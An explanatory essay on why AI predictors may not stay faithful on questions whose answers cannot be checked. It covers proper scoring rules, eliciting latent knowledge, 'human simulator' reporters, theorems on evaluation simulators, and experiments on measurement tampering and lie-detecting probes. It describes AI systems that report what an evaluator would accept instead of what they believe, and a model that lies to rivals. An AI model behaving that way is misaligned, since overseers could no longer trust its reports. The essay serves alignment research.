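# Keeping a predictor faithful after its outputs can no longer be checked

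## Predictions that are scored and predictions that are not

A predictor takes a question or a piece of context and returns a probability for each possible answer. Examples include a weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain, a hospital program that estimates the risk of a heart attack from a heart tracing, and a language model, which gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. Developers train a predictor by collecting cases in which somebody observed the answer (the training data), scoring the predictor's probabilities against those answers, and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the scores.

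People then ask the predictor new questions. Often the answer becomes known later and anyone can check the prediction. But the answers to some of the most useful questions never become known, such as what would have happened under a different treatment, whether a program hides a flaw that no reviewer can find, or what a person would conclude after a year of thought. A predictor is faithful if it keeps reporting its best estimate of what its makers meant to ask about, whether or not anyone will score the answer. Good scores in training don't guarantee this. The problem extends well beyond forecasting, because most current AI starts out as a predictor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the field's methods as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

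### Scores that reward the true probability

Training needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Write q for the reported probability of some event. The quadratic score, which most people call the Brier score, charges a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score charges −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. (Many papers flip the sign and maximize a reward. It comes to the same thing.)

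Both rules are proper. In the standard definition, which Dawid and Musio (2014) give in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes p can do no better, in expectation, than to report p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose the forecaster's probability of rain is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The table includes two more reported probabilities. It also shows the logarithmic penalty and, for contrast, a naive rule whose reward equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

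| Reported probability of rain | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected payout, naive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the naive rule is improper. A forecaster who is 70% sure gets a higher expected score the closer the reported probability is to 1, and so does best by claiming certainty.

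The Brier score penalties in the table follow a simple formula. With belief p and report q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no choice of report can lower it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero when q = p and 0.04 when the predictor believes 0.7 but reports 0.9.

The logarithmic score is much harsher at the extremes, where a report of zero for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The Brier score needs no cap, but programmers usually cap the logarithmic score, which makes it improper near the ends of the scale. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, gives an example. Suppose the rule treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and the true probability of an event is 0.0005. Reporting zero then scores slightly better than reporting the true probability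 if the event doesn't happen, and the same if it does.

Language models are already trained with a proper scoring rule, since minimizing cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, is the same as maximizing the logarithmic score over text (*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, 2026). Researchers now apply such rules to whole forecasts too. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the news up to a cutoff date and asked for the probability that an event would occur by a later date. A separate, frozen model looked up the outcome in later news, and the forecaster received the logarithmic score as its reward. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and roughly halved its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

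Properness settles which report is best. It doesn't promise that training will find it. In a later experiment, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model under five strictly proper rules, with the same data and settings, and got five somewhat different forecasters. Calibration error on 965 held-out questions ran from 0.043 under the logarithmic rule to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on errors near 50%, against 0.110 for the untrained model. (The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller gaps may be noise.)

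### How outcomes go missing

Each of these formulas contains the outcome, so the penalty can't be computed if the outcome is never revealed. Dawid and Musio present scoring as a game in which the forecaster quotes probabilities and Nature later reveals the outcome.

The clearest example of a prediction that can't be scored is one about a hypothetical event. One question in the five-rule experiment was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 8, 2026. The vote count settles that question, but no count can settle whether he would have won against a different opponent.

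A prediction can also be about a latent variable, meaning a real fact that the people asking cannot observe directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a weather reporter, an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun was shining is a latent variable here. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it, but the developers have no sunshine reading to check its answers against.

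Some outcomes will arrive too late to be used in training. The questions in the five-rule experiment all resolve within 7 to 90 days, and the researchers dropped any that they could not resolve unambiguously. This is sensible, but it means the training data contain only checkable questions. A model can train on whether US consumer prices rise by at least 4% in the March 2026 report, but the answer to the same question about March 2076 will come too late for anyone training a model now.

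Some predictions go unscored because the test that would check them is too burdensome to give everyone. Doctors get a definitive look at the heart's arteries by threading a catheter into them, and they do this only to patients who already worry them. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms from catheterized patients and predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The models reached an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The untested patients had no catheter result, so the researchers used major cardiac events over the next 30 days as a substitute outcome. That change may explain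 part of the drop, but noise alone in the substitute would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to which patients get tested. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets a catheter only if something else looks wrong, such as symptoms or a blood test that the model never receives. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with disease that an ECG can't show, and the model learns that association in training. Among untested patients, the association is absent or reversed. Under the settings of their simulation, when testing is fully targeted, the odds of hidden disease for the lowest-risk ECG are about six times higher among tested patients than in the population. For the highest-risk ECG, they are no higher.

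Acting on a prediction can also remove the case it described. Many patients are comatose after a cardiac arrest, and if doctors judge recovery unlikely they may withdraw life support. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the judgment was right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or a terminal event such as organ failure hid whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued, and the researchers treat these estimates as informed guesses and not as the truth. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well still gave substantially different probabilities for the others. (Performative prediction, in which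 publishing a prediction changes the outcome, is a related trouble, but there an outcome does arrive.)

These cases overlap, since the comatose patient's recovery under continued treatment is also a hypothetical. They differ in whether the outcome could be checked later. An election that didn't take place will never have a result, but a hospital could pay for more catheters, and something latent can become observable. Neptune, an example from Friedl and colleagues, was latent for astronomers who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846.

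### Three ways to be wrong

A bad answer to an unchecked question can have different causes, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts as the labels. They then give it code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to detect, and the system answers "correct".

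The system may say "correct" despite the flaw because nothing in its input or training exposes the flaw. It may instead be predicting the engineer's verdict, because it was trained on those verdicts, and the engineer would say "correct". Or it may have detected the flaw and reported otherwise because agreeing with the engineer earned reward. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that outputs what its evaluator would mark as correct.

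Medicine has clear examples of the first two. Unstable angina, a form of reduced blood flow to the heart, can occur with a normal ECG, and no amount of training will let a model find it in a tracing that doesn't show it. Shen and colleagues describe an example of the wrong target, an older practice of labeling every patient who died after withdrawal of life support as someone who would not have recovered. Classifiers trained on those labels largely learn when doctors stopped treatment rather than who could have recovered.

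Predicting the wrong target and withholding an answer can overlap. A system that predicts the engineer's verdict might also have, in its internal computation, a good estimate of whether the code works. The remedy depends on whether that better estimate exists. Richer inputs help a predictor that lacks information, and better labels help one that has learned the wrong target. If the system already has the right estimate but outputs something else, more information about code won't help, and the developers have to change what determines the output.

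### Truthful, honest and faithful answers

Friedl and colleagues separate two standards that everyday speech tends to run together. An answer is truthful if it is true: the system says that a variable has a certain value, and it does. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system itself treats as most probable, given what it has observed. Truthfulness depends only on the world. Honesty depends also on the system's own model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues represent as a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. (They use "belief" in this thin sense and don't commit themselves on whether an AI system has a mind.)

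In the paper's story of the weather reporter, the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. The reporter learns of the fault, and the developers check its answers against a different station, so a capable reporter stops repeating the gauge's reading and works from the remaining measurements. In slightly different versions of the story, an honest answer can be false and a dishonest one can be true. If the reporter has no sign of the fault and says "no wind" during a gale, its answer is honest but false. If it has learned of the fault and rates wind as likely, but says "no wind" because its evaluator relies on the same broken gauge, its answer is dishonest, even if the air happens to be still that day. The paper's own example of the difference between honesty and truth is a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and follows one of their rare wrong calls.

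Friedl and colleagues prove that truth and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. They also prove that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee honesty, so rewarding true answers is not enough to ensure it.

Their definition of honesty concerns a single best guess. A predictor reports probabilities, so the standard for faithfulness must be stricter. If the weather reporter's probabilities are 0.6 for sun, 0.2 for rain and 0.2 for fog, then "sunny" is the honest answer. A report of 0.99 for sun would still make sun the most likely outcome, but only a report of 0.6 would be faithful. That number must also be the probability of actual sunshine, not of what an evaluator would write down. A faithful predictor can still be badly wrong if it has poor information.

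If a predictor's belief is 0.7 but it reports 0.9 on a scored question, the Brier rule raises its expected penalty by 0.04. On a question that nobody will score, no report between 0 and 1 carries a penalty, but a faithful predictor still reports 0.7. Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from the design of scoring rules on the same basis. They note that a scoring rule works through a reward in the situation at hand, while an honest system has to answer honestly even where no reward follows.

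## Why the training data do not settle what is being predicted

A predictor's target is the quantity it actually estimates, which may not be the one its developers intended. Developers can't set the target directly and can only supply cases with answers. Usually many different rules fit those answers, and some of those rules give different answers for cases the developers never supplied.

### Five targets that fit the same data

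*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions by the machinery, and outputs the video that would follow. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences would earn a good rating even though the diamond is lost, such as one that lets a thief take it and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place.

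The owners therefore want to ask the system whether the diamond is in the room, and they can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. But other questions have the same answers in those cases. The system might instead estimate whether the camera image contains a diamond, whether the clip saved in the training archive does, or whether a person watching the video would say that the diamond is there. It might even estimate what comes next in any stream of data, from any source, that has looked like the archive so far. The table gives the answer under each target in five situations. In the last one, the diamond is safe, but a software fault saves an old clip of the empty vault.

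| Target | Diamond safe | Open theft | Theft behind a torn screen | Theft behind a perfect screen | Diamond safe, wrong clip saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of the world | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Camera image | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stored clip | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Viewer's verdict | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Any similar stream | yes | no | depends on the stream | depends on the stream | depends on the stream |

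If the training cases contain only safe diamonds and open thefts, a system gets a perfect score whether it estimates the diamond's actual state, the camera image, the stored clip or the viewer's verdict. If the developers add cases with torn screens, where the correct answer is "no", a system that estimates the camera image or the stored clip loses points, but one that estimates the viewer's verdict doesn't, because viewers notice the tear. Only a perfect screen would expose this system, and people watching a perfect screen can't supply the right answer.

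### What a million agreeing cases are worth

We can make this exact by treating the system as a Bayesian reasoner working out which rule produced the answers in its training data. It considers the intended rule, that the answers follow the state of the world, and a rival, that they follow what a viewer would say. Suppose the odds on the intended rule start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Each training case then multiplies those odds by the probability of the recorded answer under the intended rule divided by its probability under the rival.

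When the two rules agree about a case, they give the recorded answer the same probability, so the ratio is 1. After a million such cases, the odds are still 1:3. One theft behind a perfect screen changes the odds if the developers open the vault and record the true answer, "no". If 1% of recorded answers are wrong, the intended rule gives "no" a probability of 0.99 and the viewer rule gives it 0.01. The ratio is 99, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 33:1, or a probability of about 97% for the intended rule.

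The same calculation can also lower the odds on the rule the developers intended. If nobody opens the vault and a fooled viewer records "yes", the ratio is 1/99 and the odds fall to 1 to 297.

Training a neural network isn't literally Bayesian updating. The starting odds stand in for inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure more likely to arrive at one rule than at another that fits equally well. Another difference is that developers usually watch the average score, which can hide a decisive piece of evidence. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the viewer rule's penalty is about 4.6 larger than the intended rule's on the perfect-screen case when the recorded answer is "no". Averaged over a million cases, that difference is less than five millionths per case.

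### The camera

The stored clip in the table stands for training data in general. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "camera" for the whole process that turns the world into a predictor's training data, even when no physical camera is involved. For a language model, people write online about some of what happens, a program collects some of the pages, filters discard part of the collection, and more software splits the remaining text into words and word fragments. The model may need to internally estimate much of what happens earlier in this process, such as what the writer of a page was trying to do, but training rewards only its predictions of the final text.

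Even if a predictor estimates what its camera will record, it isn't obvious what counts as its camera. In one reading, which we can call the fixed-camera reading, the camera is a single physical process, such as whatever appeared on a certain set of websites between 2015 and 2022. In another, the matching-stream reading, the source of the data is unknown, and the predictor divides its probability among all the processes that could have produced the data it has received. Both readings can fit the training data equally well.

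The two readings can give different predictions as soon as somebody uses the predictor. Suppose a user types the opening of an article. A fixed-camera predictor continues it as the article would have continued had it appeared on those websites. Under the matching-stream reading, the user's typing is another stream that resembles the data, so the best continuation may be whatever the user would have typed next in a longer prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to solve that problem anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

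They worry more about simulations. Somebody with enough computing power could run a simulation that produces the same data as the real world up to some date and different data afterwards. This doesn't affect a fixed-camera predictor, since a simulated website isn't one of the websites it tracks. But a matching-stream predictor has to assign the simulation some probability, which gives whoever runs it some influence over the predictions.

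Hubinger and colleagues think the matching-stream reading is probably simpler for a model to learn, since specifying a particular physical camera takes extra information. However, considering simulations doesn't improve a model's training score, so a model might not devote capacity to them. But a very general search over explanations of the data would include simulations as a side effect. They advise keeping data collection as simple as possible, which makes the fixed camera simpler to describe. They doubt that anyone could be confident about which reading a model has learned without examining its internals.

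The arguments above are about how much information it takes to describe each rule. Hubinger and colleagues offer some behavioral evidence on a related question, whether a model's camera extends past the last date in its training data, but the evidence is unclear. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It could also reject an article dated 2050 and then accept the same article dated 2100.

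### What counts as a correct answer where there are no data

An optimal predictor is one that gets the best possible score on some collection of cases. So if we define the right target as whatever an optimal predictor would estimate, we still have to specify which cases to use and what their answers are.

Lukas Finnveden works through this in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. In chess, a program can check who won. If a system predicts a camera feed, the world eventually supplies the answer. If people label pictures, we can define the correct label for a new picture as the one the labeler would have given, even if nobody asks. Text from the internet is harder because it has no labeler whom we can hold fixed while changing the input. Finnveden's example is a prompt that begins "Hi I'm Lukas and". GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, isn't estimating how some fixed person would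 go on after finding that they had just typed those words. It has to work out what sort of person, in what sort of world, would have typed them. (In the notation of causal inference, it estimates p(y | x) and not p(y | do(x)).)

The training text covers a tiny share of the prompts that people could enter. Defining the correct continuation for the rest therefore requires a hypothetical process that would produce much more text, and Finnveden considers three such processes.

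A universal prior gives some probability to every computable way of producing data, and more to those that short programs can express. We could define correct predictions as those such a prior makes after conditioning on the training text. This definition makes the matching-stream reading the standard of correctness and has the same weakness. Some short programs may describe worlds containing agents who predict the training data accurately in order to steer later predictions. Finnveden accepts that argument and rejects the definition because almost no system would count as safe under it, even with perfect performance.

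The correct continuation could instead be the one people would give if they became very good at predicting the training text. This fits what most of us mean by generalizing sensibly. But developers want a standard for systems that predict far better than people do, and people can't say how they would generalize at a level of skill they haven't reached.

One proposal is to have people work from instructions that a computer has optimized. In the example from *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the computer searches for instructions for labeling pictures of dogs (a husky is large, fluffy and rather like a wolf) that people find plausible beforehand and that lead them to the right labels on the training pictures. People then use those instructions to label pictures from a different collection. Finnveden thinks some variant of this could be good, but that becoming confident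 in one would require solving many other alignment problems along the way. Christiano and colleagues object more specifically that the most accurate account of the world might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case people using it couldn't answer the question they care about.

Finnveden prefers to define the correct predictions using other branches of history. The definition starts from a past moment, such as the formation of the Earth or the beginning of the internet, and includes every way events could have gone from there, weighted by quantum probability. It then excludes all histories except those in which, in 2020, somebody trained a model with GPT-3's design on exactly GPT-3's training data. In most of the remaining histories, the researchers will have held some text out of training. The correct predictions are given by the distribution of that text over all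 these histories. Because the training data contain so much detail about our world, the remaining histories will closely resemble ours.

He calls this definition contrived, and it has a problem with unusual questions. For example, nobody is known to have found the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number. A prompt containing them would almost never appear by 2020, so the few histories in which it did might be very odd, and the definition would take its answer from those histories. A commenter on the post objected that the restriction to 2020 excludes simulations that our descendants might run. The definition therefore assumes that we aren't in such a simulation, and it isn't clear that a good predictor should assume that.

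Finnveden argues that, once some sensible definition is in place, a predictor with the best possible score on every case it ever met could do nothing except predict, because any deviation would make some answer worse. But good scores in training can't establish that a predictor is optimal in this sense, because it would also need the best possible score on every case it meets later.

### Direct translators and human simulators

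In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. They describe two reporters that the same training could produce. They suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by arrows, with probabilities attached, and that human evaluators reason with a different one.

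The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the variables people use. For example, people might think of the diamond's location as a single variable with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then reports the matching value.

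The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. An evaluation simulator does the same for any evaluator. If the predictor predicts a theft hidden behind a perfect screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. On training cases that people label without error, the two give the same answers and so get the same scores. If people make errors, the human simulator copies them and scores better than the direct translator.

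Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would separate the two. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 7, 23 and 61 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, but one that simulates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. This second reporter would fail only on tricks that depend on something people don't understand at all, such as an unknown way of corrupting memory by exploiting the physics of transistors.

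Developers could try to close that gap by using AI assistants to teach people more. This rules out the thorough observer as the target of prediction, but not a thorough observer with better teachers. A predictor might still learn things from data that would take far more computing to explain to a person than to learn, so each improvement in the data removes one rival target but leaves a better-informed one.

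Christiano and colleagues deliberately reason about the worst case, so they count a training method as defeated once they can describe one plausible situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. Their counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but do not show how often training would produce a human simulator.

### What can be proved about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues formalize the story as two theorems. They call a system robustly capable if it gives the best-scoring answers under every change in its environment. The evaluator awards 1 point when the system's answer matches the evaluator's own best guess, and 0 otherwise.

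The first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. Let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's answer and x what the system observes. A mistake is learnable if, for some question and some training distribution, the most probable value of E given x differs from that of Y given x. For example, the engineer who labels code might pass 90% of programs with a certain kind of timing bug that the system can recognize. For such a program, the most probable verdict is "correct" but the most probable truth is "incorrect", so the mistake is learnable. If the engineer instead presses the wrong button on a random 1% of programs, the most probable verdict is still the true one, and honest answers still score best.

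If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable system gives the answer that matches the evaluator's, because that answer scores highest. But a system that capable must also have an accurate model of its environment, so its own best guess is the true answer. So when the evaluator is wrong, the system reports an answer other than the one it rates most probable.

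A predictor that reports probabilities goes wrong even when the engineer errs less often than this. If the engineer passes only 30% of programs with the timing bug, the most probable verdict is still "incorrect" and the theorem doesn't apply. But if the developers compute the predictor's Brier score from the engineer's verdicts, properness guarantees only the true probability of a verdict. The predictor therefore does best to report a 30% chance that the program is correct, even if it is nearly certain that the program is broken.

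The second theorem assumes perfect feedback, meaning that the evaluator makes no mistakes on any training distribution, though it does make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, a system that tries to match the evaluator's answer everywhere. Giving the true answer and matching the evaluator have exactly the same best policies throughout training, so training could produce a system with either goal. An evaluation simulator would repeat the evaluator's mistakes outside the training distributions.

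Both results rest on simplifying assumptions. They assume that the developers and the system share one list of variables, so the two can't mean different things by a question. This excludes the case in which the best account of the world has no "diamond" in it. They also assume that the system is never mistaken about what it observes and that the evaluator's model of the world is correct. The first theorem further requires a setting with a single decision and a single score, in which no one way of answering is best under all conditions. The answer must affect nothing except the score, so the theorem doesn't cover a published forecast that changes events. Within those limits it holds for almost all environments, in the mathematical sense of "almost all". Friedl and colleagues add that their results apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI, as well as to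 systems that act in the world.

The theorem about perfect feedback is weaker than it may sound. It establishes only that training may produce a bad system, without giving a probability. It also assumes that the training procedure is "indifferent", meaning that it could produce any capable system, which already includes bad ones. The theorem adds that perfect feedback doesn't remove the bad ones. The short form of the result, that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee honesty, omits the assumption of indifference. A procedure can score only behavior without being indifferent, because it may be more likely to find some rules than others that score equally well.

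The theorem doesn't apply to a strategy that isn't indifferent. Developers might penalize some internal feature that simulators have and translators lack. They might also discover, without changing the training, that it reliably leads to honest answers, since indifference depends partly on what the developers know. Merely continuing a procedure until the system reaches some level of capability doesn't help, because an honest system and an evaluation simulator can both be capable.

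### Is answering well the simpler rule?

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano describes the hope that ordinary training will produce a system that answers questions honestly, and he reports that a large share of the optimists he has talked to hold some version of it. He imagines an AI system that makes money for its owner and also answers questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. The developers train it to answer questions using only those that people can answer reliably. The hope is that if the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, it will mention the merger when someone asks.

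Optimists argue that answering honestly is a simpler rule than predicting what a person would answer. The system must already have the relevant facts in some form to do its main job, so answering honestly only adds the step of translating them into words. Predicting a person's answer seems to take a good deal more. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the direct translator has to contain a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain the human concepts, all the relations among them and a procedure for reasoning with them. If training favors rules with short descriptions, it should favor the direct translator.

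Christiano has two replies. First, training answers may contain predictable errors, in which case the simulator gets the better score and simplicity may not matter. Second, many systems have to predict people anyway. A system that makes money by trading must anticipate other traders, and a language model learns from text that people wrote. Such a system needs little more to predict an evaluator's answers, because it can reuse its model of people, but it may have to build the translation from scratch.

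The size of the predictor matters too. How long it takes to describe the human simulator depends on how people think, which stays fixed as predictors improve. The direct translator, however, has to translate the predictor's concepts into ours. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translation is easy. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields, until at some point it may be longer than a description of the human simulator. So the optimists' argument looks strongest for predictors that represent the world roughly as people do. How far real systems do so is an empirical question.

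Developers could penalize computing time instead of length. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason through the video. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising than the penalties they had considered before, because the translator's advantage might grow as the predictor does. They still can't show that ordinary training questions are hard enough for that advantage to matter.

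A further refinement penalizes a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation, on the grounds that a simulator needs the finished video. This refinement does have a counterexample. A highly skilled robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if no viewer could ever tell. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalized for waiting can answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

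Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault example, invited the public to propose better solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One winning proposal imagines a series of thefts in which the screen goes up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator answers "stolen" for the first nine attempts and "safe" for the tenth, while the direct translator's answers hardly change from the ninth to the tenth. Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The Alignment Research Center replied that the internal state might be something like a list of sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a small change to the list but a large change in the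 world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

Christiano takes a middle position on how likely some good form of generalization is, given a serious effort. He has argued with people who put the chance below 25% or 50% and with people who put it above 50% or 75%.

Another of Christiano's examples helps to separate this problem from ordinary lack of practice. Developers train a forecaster to predict one day ahead and then ask it to predict 10 or 100 days ahead. He expects it to do badly at first, and then perhaps to improve a great deal after a moderate amount of further training on the longer forecasts. This training works because the developers can score each forecast once the day arrives. But it doesn't settle whether the forecaster is predicting events or the developers' records of them. If the developers score the longer forecasts against their records, a forecaster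 that predicts events and one that predicts records still get the same score wherever the records are right.

When a fact stays hidden, the developers never get the correct answer, so they can't use it for further training. Christiano points out that they can't compare training methods either, because a system that has learned the wrong rule gives answers that look just as good. They can at most practice on questions whose answers they already know but have kept out of the training data.

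## Experiments on moving from checkable to uncheckable questions

Researchers can't score a predictor on questions with no known answers, but they can imitate the situation by training a model on one set of questions and testing it on another whose answers they know but kept out of training. They then work out which target the model has carried over to the second set. The possible targets agree on the training questions, so the test questions have to be harder or of a kind that the evaluator gets wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved only that training on perfect feedback may produce an evaluation simulator, but experiments like these can show how often something similar happens in practice.

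### Early tests

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. After training only on Python programming, a version of Meta's language model LLaMA-30B judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This result alone doesn't show that the model learned to recognize when a response follows an instruction, because such models typically prefer text that a language model finds predictable, and good responses are usually predictable. The researchers therefore wrote cases that separate following an instruction from being predictable. One prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks, without capital letters, but mentions that capitals would earn the model $100. Reward models often picked the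 wrong response to offers like this. On the 15 hardest pairs, methods that draw on a model's internal representations beat ordinary training on average, but on six of those pairs they did about as well as guessing, or worse.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained a strong model on labels containing mistakes made by a weaker model, which stood in for a fallible human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarizes the results as showing that the strong model can outperform its supervisor on some tasks, which it couldn't do if it simply copied the supervisor's errors. But in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), weak supervision helped much less on unfamiliar data, and the strong model sometimes ended up worse than its supervisor. Similarly, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that on familiar data, reward models trained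 with weak supervision often came close to those trained with correct labels, but they were fragile on another dataset of the same broad kind. For a predictor that reports probabilities, the supervisor's calibration matters as well as its accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's calibration error and concludes that the weak model must be well calibrated too.

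Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, represented the diamond in the vault with short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a list that represents the vault, then a "protector" and a "robber" run code that may change the list. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate one because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the functions behind the other two. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, which always matched the truth on a trusted set of programs but sometimes didn't on an untrusted set, where the researchers withheld which programs had false measurements.

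The next task was to turn this model into a detector of real diamonds. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On a set of stories about an AI system that may fake its profits, three techniques helped, but some baselines ranked fake successes above real ones. On the most practical dataset, where the question is whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no technique made much progress.

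A model might fail such a test because it never represented the true answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, reduced that doubt by training the same model to give both right and wrong answers. When a prompt mentions Alice, the model answers correctly. When it mentions Bob, the model makes a systematic error, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two, and it recovered 89% in tests that changed the name but not the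 difficulty. Probes on the middle layers tracked the correct answer fairly reliably, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals.

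Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that a probe that seems to track the truth may instead track the answer a model is supposed to give. In the experiment, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. One model lied to rivals in every test. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the model still represented the truth. But training the second probe required true labels for conversations with rivals, and developers don't have such labels when they can't check the answers.

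### Easy labels or no labels

Developers who can't label hard questions can train a model on correctly labeled easier ones and hope that it applies the same rule to both. This approach, called easy-to-hard training, often helps. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training only on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which sorted six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, found that the benefit shrinks as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grows.

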